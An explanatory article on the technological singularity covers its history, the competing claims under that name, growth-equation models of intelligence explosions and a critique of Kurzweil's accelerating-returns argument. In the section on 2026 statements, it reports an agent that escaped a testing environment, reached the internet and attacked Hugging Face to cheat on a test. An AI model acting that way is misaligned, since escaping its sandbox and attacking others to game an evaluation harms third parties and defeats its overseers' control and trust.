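# The Technological Singularity: Accelerating Change and the Speed at Which Society Adopts New Technology

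## What people mean by the singularity

The technological singularity is a hypothetical time when technological progress starts to accelerate itself and soon changes human life in ways that people living before it could not have foreseen. The singularity thesis is the claim that such a time will come. In most current versions, this happens because artificial intelligence (AI) matches and then surpasses people at research and engineering, and goes on to invent better machines. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers developed the idea. By 2026, the heads of some of the largest AI companies were using the word to describe the present.

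Debates about the singularity are mostly about how fast humans or machines can invent things. How fast households, firms and governments adopt those inventions is a separate question with its own evidence. In principle, a society could invent things very quickly while most of its members lived much as before.

The word comes from mathematics and physics, where a singularity is a point at which some quantity becomes infinite or the usual description stops working, as at the centre of a black hole. Some models of growth contain a mathematical singularity, a finite date at which the modelled quantity reaches infinity. The singularity thesis does not require one, because someone can expect a sudden and unforeseeable upheaval and still think that every quantity will stay finite.

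### From coal to thinking machines

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the thesis back to the American historian Henry Adams, who set out a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904. Adams measured progress by coal. He roughly estimated that the power the world drew from coal had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, partly because a ton yielded three or four times as much power in 1900 as in 1840.

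A growth rate is the percentage by which something increases in a year, and a doubling time is how long it takes to become twice as large. Dividing 70 by the growth rate gives the approximate doubling time, so Adams's coal power, which doubled every ten years, was growing at about 7 percent a year. Six doublings made it 64 times larger. Growth at a constant percentage is called exponential growth, and its doubling time stays the same however large the quantity gets. Such growth accelerates in the sense that each doubling adds as much as the whole level reached before it, but not in the sense that the percentage rises. Much of the confusion about the singularity comes from mixing up these two senses.

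Adams extended the law to "Thought" and predicted that progress would come to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or earlier. His coal figures, which showed a steady doubling every ten years, did not support this prediction. A quantity that doubles at a steady rate becomes enormous but is still finite after any number of decades. For the line to turn vertical, the doubling time has to keep shrinking. Many things that double for a while also turn out to follow an S-curve, rising slowly, then fast, then levelling off at a ceiling. The early part of an S-curve looks just like exponential growth, so a run of doublings cannot by itself rule out a ceiling.

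The word "singularity" entered the discussion through the mathematician John von Neumann. In *John von Neumann*, a 1958 memoir, Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about the accelerating progress of technology and the changes it brought to how people live. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good added a mechanism, the "intelligence explosion", in which a machine better than people at every intellectual task would design machines better than itself.

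Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction novelist, developed these remarks into a doctrine. Fisher and Severini credit him with the first published statement, in 1983, that a technological singularity was inevitable, though he was less certain about the technical route to it. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge (1993) named four possible routes to superhuman intelligence: computers, large networks, close links between people and computers, and improvements to the human brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also differed from von Neumann, who seemed to him to have had only "normal progress" in mind. Vinge considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity, and thought that without it the world would only accumulate technical riches that it never properly absorbed.

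Then the inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the word to a wide public. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, which defines the singularity as a future period of technological change so fast and deep that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". Some business writers also use the word for the disruption of a single industry, which is a much smaller change. Kurzweil grants that any single technology follows an S-curve, but argues that successive technologies keep overall growth exponential. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, notes that Kurzweil predicted human-level AI around 2029 and the merging of people with computers around 2045.

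### Three claims under one name

By 2013 the futures researcher Anders Sandberg had sorted the literature into nine overlapping theories, but three are enough for most purposes: accelerating change, event horizon and intelligence explosion. *FAI FAQ draft*, a question-and-answer page about "friendly" AI, takes these three and their names from a 2007 essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

Accelerating change is the claim that technological progress has long been speeding up and will continue to do so. Adams and Kurzweil held this view and, according to Ulam's report, so did von Neumann. The event horizon, named after the boundary around a black hole from behind which no signal escapes, is Vinge's claim that people cannot know in advance what will follow once minds greater than ours exist. The intelligence explosion is Good's claim about machines designing machines.

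Vinge himself combined these meanings, and they do seem to belong together, but Yudkowsky thought they fitted badly. Kurzweil extends his curves decades past the arrival of superhuman machines, whereas the event horizon idea is that nobody can predict anything beyond that point.

Technological change can accelerate without an intelligence explosion or an event horizon. An imaginary island country trades with no one and measures its technology by output per hour of work. That output takes forty years to double, then twenty, then ten, because the island trains more engineers every year and gives them better tools. There is no intelligence explosion, because no machine on the island thinks. There is no event horizon either, because the statistical office makes roughly correct forecasts of the next decade's output and the kinds of goods in it.

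In a different history of the island, output per hour has always grown by 2 percent a year. One day the islanders build a single machine far cleverer than any of them and hand it the government. They cannot build another because the first used up the last of some rare metal. Nobody can guess what law will come next or what the island will be like in five years, yet output keeps growing at 2 percent, so the island has only an event horizon.

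Or suppose that the clever machines sit in a sealed building and design their own successors. Each generation takes less time than the one before, and within two years the newest machine is as far beyond the islanders as they are beyond mice. The islanders let it do nothing except check mathematical proofs. The island has had an intelligence explosion, but its people have scarcely noticed, because output outside the building still grows by the same 2 percent and the statistical office's forecasts remain correct.

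Vinge thought it impractical to confine a superhuman mind, so he would have objected that the building could not stay sealed. He may well have been right, but that claim about how such machines would behave needs its own argument. An intelligence explosion does not by definition produce an event horizon, and evidence for accelerating change is not in itself evidence for an explosion.

Fisher and Severini call people who expect AI to remake society "transformationalists" and divide them by how certain they are. Strong transformationalists, such as Vinge and Kurzweil, think the outcome is inevitable, while weak ones think it is likely. Fisher and Severini give the philosopher Nick Bostrom as an example of the weak kind. In 2009 he wrote that the outcome depended on present trends in technology continuing and on superintelligence being feasible.

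### Inventing a thing and using it

The sealed building also shows why the speed of invention does little to determine how daily life changes. The machines inside hold a great deal of knowledge, but nobody outside has used any of it. Economists and sociologists distinguish several terms here, which the mobile phone can illustrate.

Invention is the creation of a technology. Martin Cooper, an engineer at Motorola, made the first call on a hand-held mobile phone in 1973. Adoption is the first use of the technology by a particular person, household, firm or country, and the adoption lag is the time from invention to adoption. A banker who bought a mobile phone in 1984 had a lag of eleven years, and a farmer who got one in 2004 had a lag of thirty-one.

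Intensity of use is how much an adopter does with the technology. One owner keeps a phone in the car for breakdowns, while another talks on it all day and pays every bill with it. A survey that records only whether people own a mobile phone counts these two as the same, which is why a high rate of adoption can go with little change in how people live. Diffusion is the spread of both adoption and use through a whole population over time.

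The share of people who own a new product often follows an S-curve. It grows slowly while only a few enthusiasts buy it, speeds up, and levels off once nearly everyone who wants the product has it. The product's quality can also follow an S-curve, but not necessarily at the same time. Phones could keep spreading to new owners after they stop improving, or improve quickly while only a few thousand people own them.

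### The announcements of 2026

In May 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, closed Google's developer conference by telling the audience that they stood "at the foothills of the singularity". In an interview for Semafor's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, he said he took the word to mean "the era that we're in", and pointed to AI agents that were starting to work and to faster progress in parts of science and mathematics. His use of the word loosely describes accelerating change.

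According to La Gaceta's *Cómo piensa Demis Hassabis, el Premio Nobel de Google*, Hassabis also expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the general abilities of a human mind, within a few years, and thinks no one can predict with certainty what the world will look like afterwards. He does not expect a superintelligence to appear suddenly on a particular day. He therefore describes both accelerating change that is already under way and an event horizon still ahead, and "foothills" is a fair word for the combination.

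Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, went further in July. "We're now, like, in the singularity," he said on a podcast. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) explains the term as the threshold at which AI can improve itself, which would make this a claim about an intelligence explosion. Altman's own account, quoted at greater length in The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*, was milder. He describes an exponential curve with no single moment that marks the tipping point.

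Altman's vocabulary mixes different meanings of the singularity. In "The Gentle Singularity", an essay of June 2025, he wrote that humanity was past the "event horizon" and that "the takeoff has started". He also predicted AI systems with new scientific insights by 2026 and robots doing physical work by 2027. Vinge's argument doesn't allow for dated predictions of what lies past the horizon, so Altman is using the phrase differently. His view fits accelerating change best, though it is hard to say which kind. ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026) reports that he told a conference on December 1 that progress had accelerated sharply this year and that he expected it to do so again in 2027. A single exponential curve has a constant growth rate, and his description sounds more like a rate that is itself rising. He did not specify a measure of progress for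 either statement.

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a rival AI company, wrote "We are in the Singularity" in July in reply to a message about recent advances in AI. His statement is compatible with all three claims, but its timing suggests a fourth idea, loss of control. Days earlier, OpenAI had revealed that an agent running on two of its models had escaped a closed testing environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on a test. Brian Jackson, a research director whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, replied that the models were still pursuing a task people had set them, and that OpenAI had been able to shut them down. Popular definitions of the singularity often include loss of control, but Good's intelligence explosion does not. He left it open whether the machine would be "docile enough" to tell people how to control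 it.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, complains in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that none of these executives has defined the word. He tries several definitions and finds that none has been met. People can still switch the machines off, and nobody has merged with a computer, as Kurzweil predicted people would. To test Good's definition, Marcus uses ten tasks that an AI as good as the best humans should be able to do, and counts at most two that current systems can do. Such counts go out of date quickly. His dates from the summer, and by December Altman was citing AI's work on the hardest problems in mathematics. Marcus concedes that Hassabis's "foothills" claim is safer.

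The other replies appear in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, a round-up from August. Bostrom thinks people may be unable to tell when they cross over, just as someone falling into a large black hole would not notice passing the event horizon, even though they could no longer go back. If he is right, ordinary daily life is not evidence against Altman or Musk, but it is also hard to see what anyone could observe at the time that would support them. Bostrom is more definite about the intelligence explosion. He sees the "first stirrings" of AI that improves itself, but also a large gap, because current systems do not keep learning from experience, so working with one is like working with a brilliant recruit who is always on their first day.

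Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed talk of the singularity and of conscious AI together as "made up". Vinge had also connected the two in 1993, when he wrote of computers that might be "awake", but none of the three claims requires a machine to be conscious. A machine could design its successor, or make decisions that baffle everyone, without any inner life. Huang's remark doesn't help settle whether change is accelerating.

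Marcus also cites what he calls the "Klarna Effect", in which employers boast that AI has let them cut staff, then quietly hire people again. Some executives now attribute the rehiring to the technology's cost and limits. If the pattern is general, it is evidence against the age of abundance that Musk keeps promising. But it concerns how widely and intensively firms use AI, and firms can be disappointed with the AI they have bought while the laboratories that make it are speeding up.

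## Growth that speeds up and growth that reaches infinity

Henry Adams's "straight line to infinity" requires doublings that come closer and closer together, and even that turns out not to be quite enough. One short equation covers most of the cases people argue about:

dA/dt = kA^α

Here A is the level of technology on a chosen scale, dA/dt is the speed at which it is rising, and the constant k sets the overall pace. The growth exponent α determines how much existing technology helps to produce more. If α = 0, it doesn't help, and A rises by the same amount every year. If α = 1, doubling A doubles the speed of progress, and if α = 2, it quadruples the speed.

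Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, kA^(α − 1). When α is below 1, this rate falls as A rises, so each doubling takes longer than the one before. Progress can still look impressive, since at α = ½ A eventually grows with the square of the time elapsed. When α is exactly 1, the growth rate stays at k and growth is exponential. When α is above 1, the growth rate rises with A and growth is hyperbolic.

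When α = 2 and k = 1, dA/dt = A², so a small gain dA takes time dA/A². If A starts at 1, adding up these times gives t = 1 − 1/A as the time to reach A, or A = 1/(1 − t).

| Time t | α = ½, A = (1 + t/2)² | α = 1, A = e^t | α = 2, A = 1/(1 − t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |

At time 0.5 the hyperbola is still close to the exponential. By 0.999 it has reached 1,000, and at time 1 the formula divides by zero. The curve passes every finite value before then, so time 1 is a mathematical singularity. This happens because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Going from 1 to 2 takes half a unit of time, going from 2 to 4 takes a quarter, and the endless series of doublings fits into one unit.

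An exponent below 2 also produces a singularity, as long as it is above 1. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) wrote the exponent as (n + 1)/n and found that the singularity then occurs at time n. An exponent of 1.1 gives infinity at time 10, and 1.01 gives it at time 100. The closer the exponent is to 1, the later the singularity occurs, and at exactly 1 it never does.

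This makes the dividing line very hard to locate from data. With the same start and the same k, A reaches 7.1 at time 2 if the exponent is 0.98 and 7.7 if it is 1.02. Most measures of technology are too rough to tell those two values apart, yet A never reaches infinity with the first exponent and reaches it at time 50 with the second.

### Ceilings

Exponential growth in nature runs out of food or room sooner or later, and the standard correction is the logistic equation:

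dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

K is the ceiling, and A approaches it along an S-curve. While A is small compared with K, the subtracted term is tiny and growth is nearly exponential. Growth is fastest when A reaches half of K, then slows towards zero. Suppose k = 1, K = 1,000 and A starts at 1. At time 2 the ceiling hardly shows, with the logistic curve at 7.34 and the pure exponential at 7.39. At time 5 they are at 129 and 148, and at time 10 they are at 957 and about 22,000.

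Hyperbolic growth can hit a ceiling in the same way. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that subtracting a similar term from any faster-than-exponential equation bends its path into an S. For AI that improves AI, he suggests that the ceiling might be set by the limit of intelligence itself, the best that silicon chips or neural networks can do, a shortage of training data in some fields, or some weakness in the AI that began the process. The system's growing size and complexity could also stop its improvement before it came near any optimum. He therefore warns against assuming that an intelligence explosion would end in something close to omniscience.

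In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption. They write that in finite natural systems, frictions usually lower growth rates long before the singularity. They add that nobody knows at what point this would happen in automated AI research, which has only just begun.

### When infinity arrives and when it doesn't

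The power law kA^α is a convenient choice, but there is no particular reason why progress should follow it. Ord therefore considers the general case, dA/dt = f(A), where f is any rule that turns the present level into a speed. Gaining dA takes a time of dA/f(A), as before, so the time needed to climb from the starting level A₀ all the way to infinity is

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to ∞

If this total is finite, A reaches infinity at t*, but if it grows without limit, A never does. Ord calls this the blow-up condition and adds that f must stay above zero as A grows, since otherwise A would stall.

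For f(A) = A² with A₀ = 1, the integral comes to 1, which matches the table. For f(A) = A it comes to log A, which has no upper limit, so exponential growth takes forever to reach infinity. Between these two lies a thin band of cases, and the simplest is

dA/dt = A log A

Its growth rate is log A, which rises as A rises, so the growth is super-exponential. But the integral is now log(log A), which also has no upper limit. The solution is A₀ raised to the power e^t, a double exponential. Starting from 2.72, A reaches about 15 at time 1, about 1,600 at time 2 and about 530 million at time 3. It passes 10¹⁰⁰ before time 5.5 but stays finite at every later time. Moravec got the same result with a slightly different formula, and found that squaring the logarithm brought the singularity back.

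Ray Kurzweil, the writer who did most to popularise the singularity, preferred this in-between form. Ord reports that in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec, Kurzweil considered it more plausible than an exponent above 1, writing that "it is hard to explain how we could get infinite knowledge" from a finite world. In the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, he likewise expects growth rates so steep that they look vertical to people living through them, but still finite "from a strictly mathematical perspective".

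Ord describes how A log A might come about. Let A be the number of AI researchers working on AI, and suppose that each one's productivity rises in proportion to the logarithm of their number, because they learn a little from one another. He concedes that the band is narrow, and that duplicated effort or ideas that get harder to find could easily push progress outside it. Even so, rising growth rates alone do not imply that growth will reach infinity. Suppose some measure of AI ability grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after. If the pattern continued, the measure would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It would increase more than a thousandfold in the first year but would remain finite at every date.

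### Machines that speed up their own improvement

The classic reason to expect an exponent above 1 is that computers can help to design computers. In Ord's simplified version of a 1985 argument, AI systems do all the work of making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI systems then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on. The total time is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, so by the end of year four the computers have doubled in speed infinitely many times. This is the α = 2 equation again, with k = ¼.

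The original argument is less tidy and more interesting. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, let c be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with c = 1 at the start. He let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, and R the rate of spending on AI researchers. The community grows as money buys machines, so dc/dt = Rx. The price of computing falls faster when more researchers are working on it, so the growth rate of x is Bc, where B is a constant (he wrote A for it). He chose B so that a community of the starting size would double x every four years, as he thought the real one was doing. Combining the two equations gives

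dc/dt = B(c² − 1)/2 + R

The c² has the same effect as α = 2, and c becomes infinite at a finite date for any positive R, with spending affecting only the date. If R = 1, a year's budget at starting prices buys machines equal to the whole human community, and c becomes infinite in a little under five years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about eleven years, and with a hundredth a little over twenty-one.

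Solomonoff did not believe that growth would actually reach infinity. He wrote that such results in science usually mean the equations stop being valid somewhere near that point. He thought the weak assumption was that computing would keep getting cheaper at the same proportional rate, which had happened so far only because transistors replaced vacuum tubes and integrated circuits replaced transistors. He forecast instead that the scientific community would grow at least a hundredfold over the eleven years.

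In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), Moravec first assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computer speed by a fixed factor. If people alone produce knowledge at a steady rate, speed grows exponentially, as in the ordinary Moore's law. If computers produce it in proportion to their speed, there is a singularity. He then called his first assumption "surely too optimistic", since new discoveries often make old ones obsolete instead of multiplying their effect. When he assumed instead that speed grows only as the square of knowledge, there was still a singularity. It disappeared only when he assumed that speed grows in simple proportion to knowledge.

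Eliezer Yudkowsky had used a similar story of repeated halvings in a 1996 essay. When the economist Robin Hanson challenged it, Yudkowsky replied in a mailing-list post, *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument* (1998), that he had meant it to illustrate positive feedback. He wrote that it was not plausible as an actual scenario because nothing justified continuing the doublings forever.

### Improvement that comes in steps

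All these equations assume that a gain in ability feeds back into research immediately. In practice, someone has to design the next chip and build a factory for it, or train the next model, before it can help with the one after. Ord's main contribution is to account for this delay. He calls the time needed for one cycle of this feedback the generation time.

Suppose first that every round takes exactly one year. In each round the AI adds A² to its own ability A, which is the discrete counterpart of the α = 2 equation. Starting from 1, ability goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442 after five years. This growth is explosive by any ordinary standard, but ability stays finite after any number of years, because each round adds a finite amount and only finitely many rounds fit into that time. The same is true of any rule with larger finite steps. The smooth equation, by contrast, reaches infinity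 at time 1.

Ability can therefore reach infinity only if infinitely many rounds happen in a finite time. Ord proves that there is a singularity exactly when the generation times add up to a finite total and ability grows past every bound as the rounds go on. Generation times of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on add up to 1. Generation times of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit. If the total time is finite, adding one unit of ability each round is enough to produce a singularity.

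The simplified story about computer speeds passes this test because each doubling takes half as long as the last. It fails once any part of the loop stops getting shorter, which Ord thinks is very likely. Designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades, and improving the first, largest stage of training a model takes months. Some loops take only seconds, such as when an AI rewrites its own instructions and tools, but he expects these to stop producing gains quickly while the model itself stays the same.

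The theorem does not measure how dramatic an explosion would be. In one of Ord's examples, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies ability A by 2^A. There is no singularity, but an AI that starts at 1 has an ability more than 600 digits long after four rounds, shortly after the end of year two. In another, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years, very slightly less than 1/n, and adds 1/n to ability. This produces a singularity about a century after the start, but ability is only around 3 at the end of year two. Over the next decade, the example without a singularity would be far more concerning.

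So super-exponential growth that never reaches infinity is unusual in the smooth equations but normal once improvement comes in steps. Ord expects growth to start at the pace that human researchers set. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls and the growth rate rises, making growth super-exponential. When the generation time can fall no further, he expects growth to settle into a much faster exponential and finally level off near some ceiling.

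### A date with a spread

The smooth equations also treat progress as a steady flow and produce a single date. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) instead modeled progress as separate ideas that arrive at random times. Each idea multiplies the AI's ability by some factor, and ideas arrive more often as the AI becomes more capable. For illustration, they set the growth exponent at 1.39, a figure from a working paper on automated AI research, and started with ability doubling about every 4.5 months. With these values, the smooth equation gives a singularity after 16.65 months. In the random version, the result depends on how much each idea multiplies ability.

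| Effect of each idea on ability | Average time to singularity (months) | 5–95% range (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Up 1 percent | 16.7 | 15.5–17.9 |
| Up 10 percent | 17.0 | 13.4–21.0 |
| Doubled | 19.0 | 9.7–31.9 |
| Multiplied by ten | 25.2 | 6.9–57.0 |

The date of the explosion is nearly fixed if growth comes from many small ideas, because their randomness averages out, but it is highly uncertain if growth depends on a few big ones. Randomness affects only the date, and whether an explosion happens still depends on whether the exponent is above 1.

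As the singularity approaches, the uncertainty in the forecast shrinks only in proportion to the expected time left. With doubling-sized ideas, the standard deviation is always about 37 percent of that time, so it is about 7 months when the singularity is 19 months away on average and about 7 days when it is 19 days away. This is true even for an observer who knows every parameter of the model exactly. An observer who doesn't know the exponent is worse off. If the exponent might be barely above 1, some of the possible dates are so remote that the average waiting time is infinite, even when the explosion is certain to come eventually.

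Li and colleagues also asked how soon an observer could tell acceleration from steady exponential growth. They assumed the best case for the observer, including a complete record of ideas and the exact size of the acceleration to look for. If each idea adds 1 percent, the observer needs about 6.6 months to decide with a 5 percent error rate, which leaves about ten months on average before the singularity. If each idea brings a doubling, the observer needs nine ideas, or about 17 months, which leaves fewer than two months.

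Then they added a delay, so that an improvement helps with research only after a fixed deployment time, such as the months needed to train and release a model. The singularity disappears, however strong the feedback and however short the delay, leaving double-exponential growth. With a delay of three months and the same exponent, the logarithm of ability doubles about every 6.4 months. This agrees with Ord's theorem, and for the same reason, since a fixed delay allows only finitely many rounds of improvement by any date. The proof assumes that all the feedback is delayed, so the result would not apply if part of it acted at once, for example through an AI that improved its own working methods without being retrained.

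### What such a model can predict

Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects ability to become infinite in practice, and predictions of a literal date have a poor record. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population that reached infinity on 13 November 2026. A month before that date, Li and colleagues noted that the population was still finite. Ord interprets the infinity in these growth models as physicists often interpret one in their equations, as a sign that something the equations leave out must take over before that point. A hyperbola can still be the best description of a long stretch of progress, and it is worth using if it fits that stretch better than an exponential does.

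The stretch may also be short but contain a great deal of progress. Suppose the computers whose speed doubles after two years, then after one more year, then after six months, can never double their speed in less than a month. The first five doublings take 46.5 months, and from then on speed doubles monthly. At month 48, when their speed would have become infinite without this limit, the computers are only 64 times as fast as at the start, but a year later they are about 260,000 times as fast. The hyperbola describes their speed very well for nearly four years, but after that it correctly indicates only that something drastic is happening.

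The height of the ceiling affects the date much less. In the α = 2 table, A passes a million at time 0.999999, so growth would reach a ceiling of a million and a ceiling of a trillion at almost the same time. A modeller who trusted the equation up to the ceiling could fairly estimate when the break would come, but could say almost nothing about the level at which progress would stop.

Some measures could reach infinity without anything strange happening. One example is the average time a system runs before it makes a mistake. If the system becomes perfectly reliable at a narrow set of tasks, that average is infinite, but the share of tasks it gets right has only risen to 100 percent. Ord warns that a popular measure of AI, the length of the tasks it can complete, behaves somewhat like this. It could reach infinity in a machine that still lacked important human abilities, such as learning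 as it goes.

No finite set of measurements can settle whether growth is heading for a singularity, because that depends on the whole growth curve and the data cover only part of it. The generation time, or the length of each round of improvement, is easier to observe. Ord suggests that governments require the leading AI companies to report theirs, especially for the main stages of training. If a company's rounds keep getting shorter, its growth rate can keep rising. Once they stop getting shorter, a true singularity is out of reach, though progress could still be uncomfortably fast. Speeding up today's research tenfold, with no change in the shape of the curve, would fit a decade of progress into each year.

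## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil bases his expectation of extreme but finite growth on a theory of history. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argued that evolution speeds itself up, first in living things and then in technology, and that plotting the historical record shows this. He restated the law in books published in 2005 and 2024.

Kurzweil's argument starts with feedback, in which each stage of an evolutionary process produces better methods for the next stage to use. DNA allowed life to keep a record of what had worked, and computer-aided design helps engineers design the next computer. Money provides a second kind of feedback, because a process that becomes more cost-effective attracts more resources, which raises the growth rate itself. When one method, which Kurzweil calls a paradigm, reaches the top of its S-curve, people switch to another,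 and the joined curves form one continuing exponential. He treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution, so he applies the law to everything from the first cells to microchips.

Kurzweil estimated that the rate of paradigm shifts, his measure of overall technical progress, was doubling every decade. From this he derived his best-known figure, that the twenty-first century would contain about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. To get that number, he has to count each decade at the rate reached by its end, which gives 20 years of progress for the first decade, 40 for the second, 80 for the third, and 20,460 for the century. Smooth doubling gives about 14,800. A bigger problem than this difference is that nobody has a unit for measuring a year of progress. The law's best evidence comes from computing, where progress can be measured in units.

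### Computing power per dollar

Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers, from the machines of the 1890 US census to the personal computers of his day, by how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy. On a logarithmic scale, steady exponential growth appears as a straight line, but his points curved upwards. The machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation by Intel's Gordon Moore that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes only the last of these.

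To explain the upward curve, he let W be the knowledge of how to build computers. Computing power per dollar is proportional to W, and more powerful computers add to W faster, which on its own gives plain exponential growth. He then let N be total spending on computation, so that

dW/dt = cNW

where c is a constant. The growth rate of W is now cN. If spending grows exponentially, so does the growth rate, and W follows a double exponential, the same shape that the equation dA/dt = A log A produces. (The final formula in his derivation is not a double exponential, because its powers multiply out to t², but the curve he fitted to the machines is.)

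This equation predicts far too much acceleration. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil described a computer industry that had grown from a handful of projects in the 1940s to more than a trillion dollars in annual revenue. If the growth rate rose in proportion to spending, even a thousandfold increase in N would have cut a three-year doubling time to about a day, but on his own plot it fell only to about a year. The growth rate evidently rose much less than in proportion to spending, and the equation has no term for these diminishing returns.

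The curve Kurzweil fitted to the data did not depend on this derivation. The curve implied that the doubling time would shrink to about 11 months by 2023, when a dollar would buy about 220,000 times as much computing as in 2005. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil reported that the actual increase was about 11,200-fold after inflation.

| Period | Doubling time of computing per dollar |
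|---|---|
| 1910–1950 (2001 essay) | 3 years |
| 1950–1966 (2001 essay) | 2 years |
| Around 2001 (2001 essay) | 1 year |
| 1959–2005 (worked out from the 2024 book) | 20 months |
| 2005–2023 (2024 book) | 16 months |

The essay and the book count slightly different machines, so the comparison is rough. Growth of 11,200-fold in 18 years is very fast, but it is about a twentieth of what the curve implied. The newer figures show only slight acceleration, so most of the upward curve that first impressed Kurzweil has gone. He now describes the long-run trend as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, which is ordinary exponential growth.

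Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019, when transistors would be only a few atoms wide. Transistor counts have kept rising since then. Harper's *Change that's too fast for humans* lists 2,300 transistors on Intel's first microprocessor in 1971, 16 billion on Apple's M1 chip in 2020 and 92.2 billion on an Nvidia graphics chip in 2025. The first two figures imply a doubling every 26 months. The rise since 2020 overstates the trend, because the Nvidia chip is physically much larger than the M1. Transistor counts also do not show whether each transistor is still getting smaller or cheaper at the old rate, and Kurzweil's own price series stops in 2023. The three-dimensional nanotube circuits that he expected to replace flat silicon chips have not done so.

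### One S-curve after another

Technologies can replace one another without producing exponential growth. If a new technology arrives every ten years and each has a performance ceiling ten times higher than the last, performance rises tenfold per decade. But if the ceilings go 10, 20, 30, 40, growth is linear, and if each successor takes longer to arrive than the last, progress slows. Kurzweil's law therefore requires successors that arrive without growing delays and raise the ceiling by a similar factor each time. Computing has had at least four such successors, but it is also the field with the best record.

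Kurzweil answered the usual objection, that exponential growth stops when food or room runs out, by arguing that an evolutionary process has almost unlimited resources. Each stage makes more powerful tools for the next, and a changing environment keeps offering new options. He thought the physical limits of computing would not matter for a couple of centuries.

Readers argued about this in the comments on *Singularity draft review* (2005), which the economist John Quiggin posted as John Q. Tyler Emerson defended Kurzweil by citing the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that a one-kilogram computer could in principle perform about 10⁵⁰ calculations per second. Another reader replied that many things go on for hundreds of years and then stop. Lloyd's estimate shows that the final physical limit is very far away, but not that engineers will find the next technology before the current one levels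 off.

### The milestone plot

Kurzweil relies on lists of major events for the period before computers. In the 2005 book, he plotted how long ago each event happened against the time until the next one, using logarithmic scales for both. The events range from the origin of life through the Cambrian explosion, agriculture and printing to the World Wide Web. The points lie close to a straight line, which he took as evidence of continuous acceleration over billions of years.

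Such a line can easily appear without any acceleration. On Kurzweil's list, two billion years separate the origin of life from the next event, and fourteen years separate the personal computer from the Web. In both cases the gap is roughly half the time from the earlier event to the present. A historian with no theory of progress who remembers recent events better than older ones might pick one event from 1,000 years ago, one from 500, one from 250, and so on. Each gap would be half the age of the earlier event, so the points would form a perfectly straight line whatever had actually happened.

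Such a line also depends on when someone draws it. If the gaps between events keep halving, they add up to a finite total, and they end at the date from which the historian measures how long ago each event happened. A scholar in 1500 who remembered the past in the same way would have found history converging on 1500. Read literally, Kurzweil's plot puts the singularity at about the time he drew it, not in 2045.

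Kurzweil argued that the choice of events makes little difference. He combined fifteen lists, including ones from Carl Sagan, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History, and got a thicker line with the same slope. This is a good answer to the suspicion that he chose events to suit his theory. It does not address historians' tendency to remember recent events better than distant ones, because the compilers of all fifteen lists were looking back from roughly the same time.

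The technology writer Kevin Kelly titled his critique of Kurzweil's growth arguments "The Singularity Is Always Near", which also describes the problem with the plot. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) began by explaining that his metaphor refers to the event horizon of a black hole, not to a point of infinity. This clarifies what he means by "singularity", but it doesn't resolve the problem with the plot's straight line.

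The physicist Theodore Modis had merged lists like these into 28 "canonical milestones", which Kurzweil reprinted as support for his law. Modis measured the growth of complexity by the spacing of the milestones and fitted both an exponential and a logistic curve. Both fit the past fairly well, but Modis, unlike Kurzweil, preferred the logistic, on which the rate of change was already near its peak and would soon decline. The years since then should help decide between the curves, but someone would first have to settle whether the smartphone, gene editing and AI language models count as three milestones or one.

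### The complexity brake

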